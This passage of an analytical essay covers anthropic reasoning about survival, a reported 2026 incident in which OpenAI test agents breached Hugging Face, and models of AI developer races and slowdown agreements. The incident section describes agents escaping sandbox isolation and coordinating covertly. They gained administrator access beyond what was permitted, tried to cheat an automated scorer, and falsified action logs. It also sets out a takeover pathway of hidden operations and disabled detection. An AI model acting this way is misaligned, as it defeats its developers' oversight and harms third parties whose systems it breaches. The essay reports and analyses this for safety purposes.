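The main critic, Thomas, uses nearly the same model in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* and reaches the opposite conclusion. Thomas accepts that survivors see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but argues that survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel out.

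With the numbers above, suppose life survived ten periods with exactly one eruption, and compare a world where the chance of an eruption is 50% per period with one where it is 10%. Life is 154 times as likely to survive all ten periods in the world with rare eruptions. Among survivors, a history with one eruption is 3.9 times as likely if eruptions are frequent. Dividing 154 by 3.9 gives odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of rare eruptions, the same odds the record would imply if eruptions never killed anyone. The chance of surviving an eruption cancels out because the likelihood under each hypothesis includes it as a factor once for every eruption in the record.

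The disagreement is about whether survivors may treat their own survival as evidence. Someone who thought she would probably die, and then finds herself alive, has good reason to doubt that the danger was so great, even though she could never have observed any other outcome. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* considers a Cold War case in which the risk of nuclear extinction was equally likely to be high, with a 1% chance of survival, or low, with a 90% chance. Even under a rule that treats each observer as a random draw from all the observers in her world, survival reduces the probability of high risk from 50% to 1.1%.

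Thomas's argument seems right for the record of past events, and it is consistent with the updating rule for thresholds, under which survival is also evidence. The dispute matters little for AI incidents so far. Everyone survived them, so Q and the overconfidence parameter are both 1, and no incident is missing from the record because it killed the observers. The record has gaps for other reasons, such as companies noticing an incident late or never publishing it.

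### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The test used many AI agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, agents found ways to communicate and get online, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used a shared message board and about 700 that took part in the attack.

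The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to METR, they already knew how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the cheating would not have improved their results.

The first signs appeared long before OpenAI understood what was happening.

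| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before OpenAI's alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents during training | 68 |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | 54 |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal service | 23 |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of that service | 15 |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board after OpenAI rebuilds the service | 11 |
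| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | 8 |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert leads staff to investigate | 0 |

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access and messages between agents. But the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so they closed the security gaps they knew of and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. It resembles the case in the last column of the table on step sizes, in which warnings exist but reach the decision-maker too late. Dillon and Tinsley's research on people who dismiss near misses explains it less well, because the people who restarted the tests had not been told the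 most important part of what happened.

OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the attack on Hugging Face either. METR found that the attack wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, but does not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests three days later, after its alert. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

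METR's findings are the more independent of the two accounts, but not fully independent. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted free computing worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also relied on AI systems to analyse most of the material. The period they studied ended on 13 July, so the evidence for the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster comes from OpenAI's account.

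### Nearness, exposure or poor containment

The catastrophe most closely related to this incident is AI systems taking control of the company that builds them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes one way this could happen. Agents would first set up a hidden operation inside the company and disable the systems meant to detect it. They would then bring later, more capable models into the operation as the company handed over more of its work. Eventually they would control AI development, and governments and armies would depend on AI.

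The agents in July took several of the early steps on this path. They escaped their isolation, cooperated on a large scale, gained control of part of the developer's computers and worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined, although it saw no agent successfully alter a record after the fact. But the agents took these steps to pass a test, and neither report describes an attempt to survive the end of the test or to gain power for its own sake. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part.

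Exposure can explain much of the incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% of them joined the message board. It had also given them tasks that encouraged cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. METR considers many of the discussed tasks impossible.

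Containment was also weaker than it could have been. OpenAI did not apply the protections it uses for its public products. It later found that adding the public ChatGPT's instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. Its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning was also not running. OpenAI calculates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

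But other evidence points to a change in the models. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment at an increasing rate and communicated with each other without authorisation more often. These are rates, so a larger number of agents cannot explain the increases. OpenAI thinks that training rewarded the probing and so may have strengthened it. The agents also achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, so a developer who tests one agent at a time may underestimate what they can do.

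The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can defeat a developer's controls for weeks without the right people noticing, and that some of their training made them more inclined to try. It is weaker evidence about how close AI is to a takeover, because containment was so poor that such an incident could have happened well before AI reached that threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the incident was 50% likely if the threshold was near and 10% likely if it was far away. An observer who initially put the chance that it was near at 10% should raise her estimate to 36%. If the test conditions made the incident 40% likely even far from the threshold, she should raise it only to 12%.

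Cotra sees the danger as much closer. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, but found hundreds working together on long projects. Her judgement deserves weight because she studied the records, but there is no agreed scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. She also predicts, more specifically, that the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. Such an operation would be an early step towards a takeover.

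She also doubts that the next warning will be as clear, since these agents were not trying very hard to deceive human investigators. Future agents might try harder, which would reduce the 60% chance of noticing a warning at each stop in the illustration with the warning zone. If that chance fell to 20%, steps of 0.5 would give only a 36% chance of a warning before the crossing, instead of 84%. Small steps add less safety if models get better at hiding incidents as they approach the threshold.

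### How OpenAI responded

After the incident, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", the company isolated the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. By late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, while the company used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. OpenAI thus took smaller steps after a warning, and the pause gave staff time to close the security gaps and gather evidence.

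The company also now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and testing that uses tools and involves models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule leads to many stops for false alarms but fewer missed warnings. That is reasonable when a stop is brief and a missed warning could be disastrous, provided that frequent interruptions don't lead staff to explain alarms away.

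These measures make OpenAI more likely to notice the next incident, so a rise in the number it reports could mean that its models have become more dangerous or only that the new monitoring works. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how often similar behaviour occurred before the breach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to search training data for this purpose, interview staff and run the models. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears, which could show whether the July attack came from a fixable fault in training or from capabilities that the next model will share.

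## Several actors facing the same threshold

When OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, its competitors were free to carry on. In the models described so far, a single decision-maker receives the whole benefit of a step and bears the whole loss if it goes wrong. When several developers can take the next step, the one that goes furthest sets the risk for all of them. They all suffer the catastrophe if it crosses the threshold, and if it doesn't, the others learn that its level is safe.

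A developer who lets a rival go first saves some development costs but avoids none of the danger, because the rival's step endangers everyone's income just as much as the developer's own step would.

### How far n actors go

Suppose that n users share the resource in the toy model. The level x is now the total they take, each earns x/n, and each keeps the whole of anything extra she takes. As before, a step of size δ adds δ to her income and carries a risk of λ(x)·δ, but she now stands to lose only her own x/n, so she keeps going as long as

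λ(x) · x / n < 1.

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and b, n users stop at n·b/(n + 1), while a single owner stops at b/2. The table shows the results for b = 10.

| Users | Stopping level | Chance of crossing on the way from 0 | Average total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 67% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 75% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 91% | 0.8 |

The dilution applies only to losses that the users divide between them. Suppose that a crossing also causes each user a separate loss of 5 a year, for example by damaging her health. Ten users then stop at 4.5 instead of 9.1. They still go too far, because together they would lose 50 a year on top of their income, and a single owner who counted all of that would never start.

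The rule also assumes that each user keeps her gain permanently, but an AI developer may keep hers only until rivals catch up. If rivals could copy her immediately, she would get only δ/n from the step, n would cancel out of the rule, and she would again stop at 5. With three developers and a discount rate of 10% a year, she would stop at 5.2 with a six-month head start, at 6.0 with a three-year head start, and at 7.5 only if her lead were permanent.

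This is an argument for open-weight models, which anyone can download. If they followed the strongest models by six months and let everyone catch up, they would remove most of the incentive to go too far. But a lead of a few months may be worth much more than calculated here if the leader can use it to lock in customers or speed up its own research.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Gan notes that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Published weights also reach people who want to misuse them.

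### Known and uncertain thresholds in the laboratory

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how people behave when they share a threshold. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, which stood for cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

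When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, and all ten groups that knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20 succeeded. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups bought only 77 chips on average. Nine of them were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance of escaping it. Students in these groups had pledged about 16 chips each, slightly more than those who knew the threshold, but bought only half as many.

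The students' incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each. The tenth would save €5.25 by buying nothing, but her group would then miss the threshold and she would lose €15. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

With a range of 100 to 200, each chip bought within the range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and she gets €0.05 back directly, so a €1 chip brings her €0.20 and the whole group €2. The group would do best to buy 200 chips, but each member does better by keeping her money.

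A narrower range makes each chip more effective. An expensive chip pays for itself when the range is at most

15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8

chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ranges on both sides of the line.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
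|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation partly returned when the range was 10 chips wide, and the six groups that fell short at that width still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. With a range of 20 chips, no group avoided the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups, so they should not count as a second confirmation.

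The line at 15.8 chips depends on the size of the loss. If each student stood to lose €150, the line would move to 158 chips, and the range from 100 to 200 would fall inside it. In theory, there is therefore more hope of avoiding a catastrophe that would ruin the people who cause it, provided that they believe in it. But even inside the line, buying nothing remains an equilibrium, because each student will buy only if she expects the others to.

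Warnings could narrow the range of possible thresholds after people have started to act. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with groups of six who contributed money over ten rounds. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these learned a narrower range halfway through.

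With a threshold of $120, 90% of the groups that knew it would have succeeded, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain. The success rate would have been 40% for groups warned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and 70% for groups warned that it was between $108 and $132. There were only ten groups of each kind, so the increase from 30% to 70% could have been chance, but the narrower warning clearly raised contributions. Only two of the groups that received it gave the $132 that would have made them safe, which works out to $22 of the $40 each member started with.

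### Holding at a level known to be safe

Fear of an uncertain threshold is a better deterrent in Diekert's model, where several users share a renewable resource and know that their present level of use is safe. Each can keep to an equal share or take more. If someone takes more and the resource survives, all users share the larger safe amount from then on. When the present level is valuable enough, no user gains by taking more while the others keep to their shares, and use can stay at that level forever.

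The table applies Diekert's formulas to a threshold equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. In the model, wellbeing rises with the square root of income, and users value next year's wellbeing at 80% of this year's.

| Users | Lowest safe level at which they can hold | Where they go from a safe level of 4 | Chance that this step crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | They stay at 4 | 0% |
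| 5 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 31% |
| 10 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 72% |

Larger groups again go further, but patience weakens the effect. If users value next year's wellbeing at 95% of this year's, ten users can stay at 4.3, and from 4 they move only to 4.4, with a 6% risk. A user who takes a step keeps the extra income to herself for only one year before the others share it. Patient users care little about that one year, so they stop close to where a single owner would.

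Holding still also requires trust. A user who expects all the others to grab as much as they can should do the same, so immediate depletion is always another equilibrium. Diekert shows that with ten users and the less patient discounting, a user should still hold back at many safe levels even if she thinks there is a 50% chance that all the others will grab.

Diekert attributes the contrast with the earlier experiments mainly to time, since the students decided once, whereas the users return every year to a resource they want to keep. The starting point probably matters at least as much. The students were heading for disaster and had to pay to avoid it, but Diekert's users are safe unless one of them moves closer to the threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues' groups had ten rounds and could see what everyone had given, yet uncertainty still made outcomes worse. Their game paid out only at the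 end, so it is not a clean test, but it suggests that repetition alone is not enough to solve the problem.

Both findings can be right, because an uncertain threshold may keep people at a level they know is safe without persuading them to make sacrifices to retreat from a dangerous one. AI fits Diekert's case only if current models are safe to keep using, present revenue is good enough, and developers can see whether their rivals have advanced. The last condition is a particular problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

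### Why companies warn and race

Some heads of AI companies say that the technology could be catastrophic but keep building it as fast as they can. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't assume they are insincere. In its model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies in the model, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises.

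Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost each of four companies 100, and that a safe win is worth 60. If three of them race, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, so the fourth expects to lose 30 by staying out. If it joins, the chance rises to 32%, but it wins a quarter of the safe races, and its expected loss falls to 21.8. It should join, although all four would be better off if nobody raced. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.)

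A company in this position has good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita says that such calls need not come only from public spirit, since common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a company that mainly wanted rules to keep out newcomers would behave much the same, so outsiders can't tell which motive a company has just because it issues warnings while rushing ahead.

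In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when it arrives if there are few companies, because they can put more into safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous if there are many.

Gan separates two reasons why companies go too fast. Each company bears only part of the danger it adds, as in the n-user rule, and each also wants to win commercial leadership. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies get from AI that automates the writing of machine-learning code to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

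Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of that gap in risk. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would put half their computing power into research. The result shows how strong a contest would have to be to produce such a race, but it is not evidence that real companies race for this reason. The contest's share also falls to 65% when Gan averages over both orders of removing the two causes.

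### What one developer's halt changes

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, 4 has proved safe, and the leading developer plans to go to 7. The risk is 50%. If she halts at 4 and her rival goes to 7, the risk is still 50%, and her halt changes only who might cross the threshold and when. If her halt leads the rival to stop at 6, the risk falls to 33%. If the rival also halts at 4, the risk disappears.

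The effect of a halt thus depends mostly on how rivals respond, and the models differ on this. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when a company credibly commits to a slower and safer course. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than the same rule applied to every company. Even if a rival later follows the same path, the delay can be useful, provided someone improves the safeguards in the meantime.

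A greater danger doesn't always lead to more restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which players race however large the catastrophe would be. If a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, a player faces the same catastrophe whether it goes first or second, so the size of the catastrophe can't affect its choice.

Fudenberg and Koh instead model companies that observe and respond to each other, and find that a higher hazard favours restraint. Suppose two companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both advanced only as fast as safety did. With a constant hazard, both do better at the slower pace if racing carries a yearly risk of catastrophe above 10%. But at intermediate hazards, racing and the slower pace are both equilibria, so each company may race only because it expects the other to. Racing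 stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is high.

The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* challenges the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, then they will". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by advancing whatever the other does. But if each side would rather stop once it was sure the other had stopped, the obstacle is uncertainty about the other side, which inspections could help reduce.

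### Should a careful developer stay in front?

A developer who worries about safety may conclude that she should lead the race. Pausing while behind does not directly lower the highest capability level among developers, whereas a leader can pause without immediately losing her place. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader does this when its capabilities get too far ahead of safety. A leader may also see new dangers first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that ignoring safety makes development faster and easier, so the least careful developers may otherwise arrive first. Anthropic relied on a related argument when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

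This plan is weak because rivals keep advancing behind the leader. Suppose she reaches a capability of 7, with safeguards that lower the effective level to 5. A year later, a rival reaches 7 with no safeguards, which raises the effective level the world faces to 7. Her lead has helped only if she used the year to strengthen society's defences or to change what the rival does, for instance by sharing her safeguards or getting a common rule adopted.

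To get ahead, the careful developer also had to take the new steps herself, and some of them might otherwise have come later or not at all. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races whenever it is behind, so her lead shrinks throughout a pause. If several developers each believe that they are the careful one, the argument for getting ahead implies that all of them should race.

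### Agreements to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

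The executives' support fits the race models, in which companies would welcome a slower race as long as their rivals slowed down too. It doesn't show that any company would slow down first.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects audits to lower the risk if they lead companies to work harder on safety, but doesn't expect them to slow the race. In the main scenario, making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common limit on research.

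The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the first meeting was due by November. The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mention exchanging views on risks and benefits but do not mention limiting development.

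On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two presidents were to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen that month, with another summit expected in Miami in December. Shared tests and incident reports could reduce uncertainty about where the danger lies, but in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, a modest reduction did not restore cooperation.

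Barrett and Dannenberg recommend agreements that give countries a reason to join even when fear of the threshold is not enough to persuade them. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so each country wanted to join once enough others had. An AI agreement could similarly reserve access to advanced chips for countries that accept a common limit. It would also need inspections of unreleased models, since a developer could otherwise exceed the limit long before anyone else noticed.
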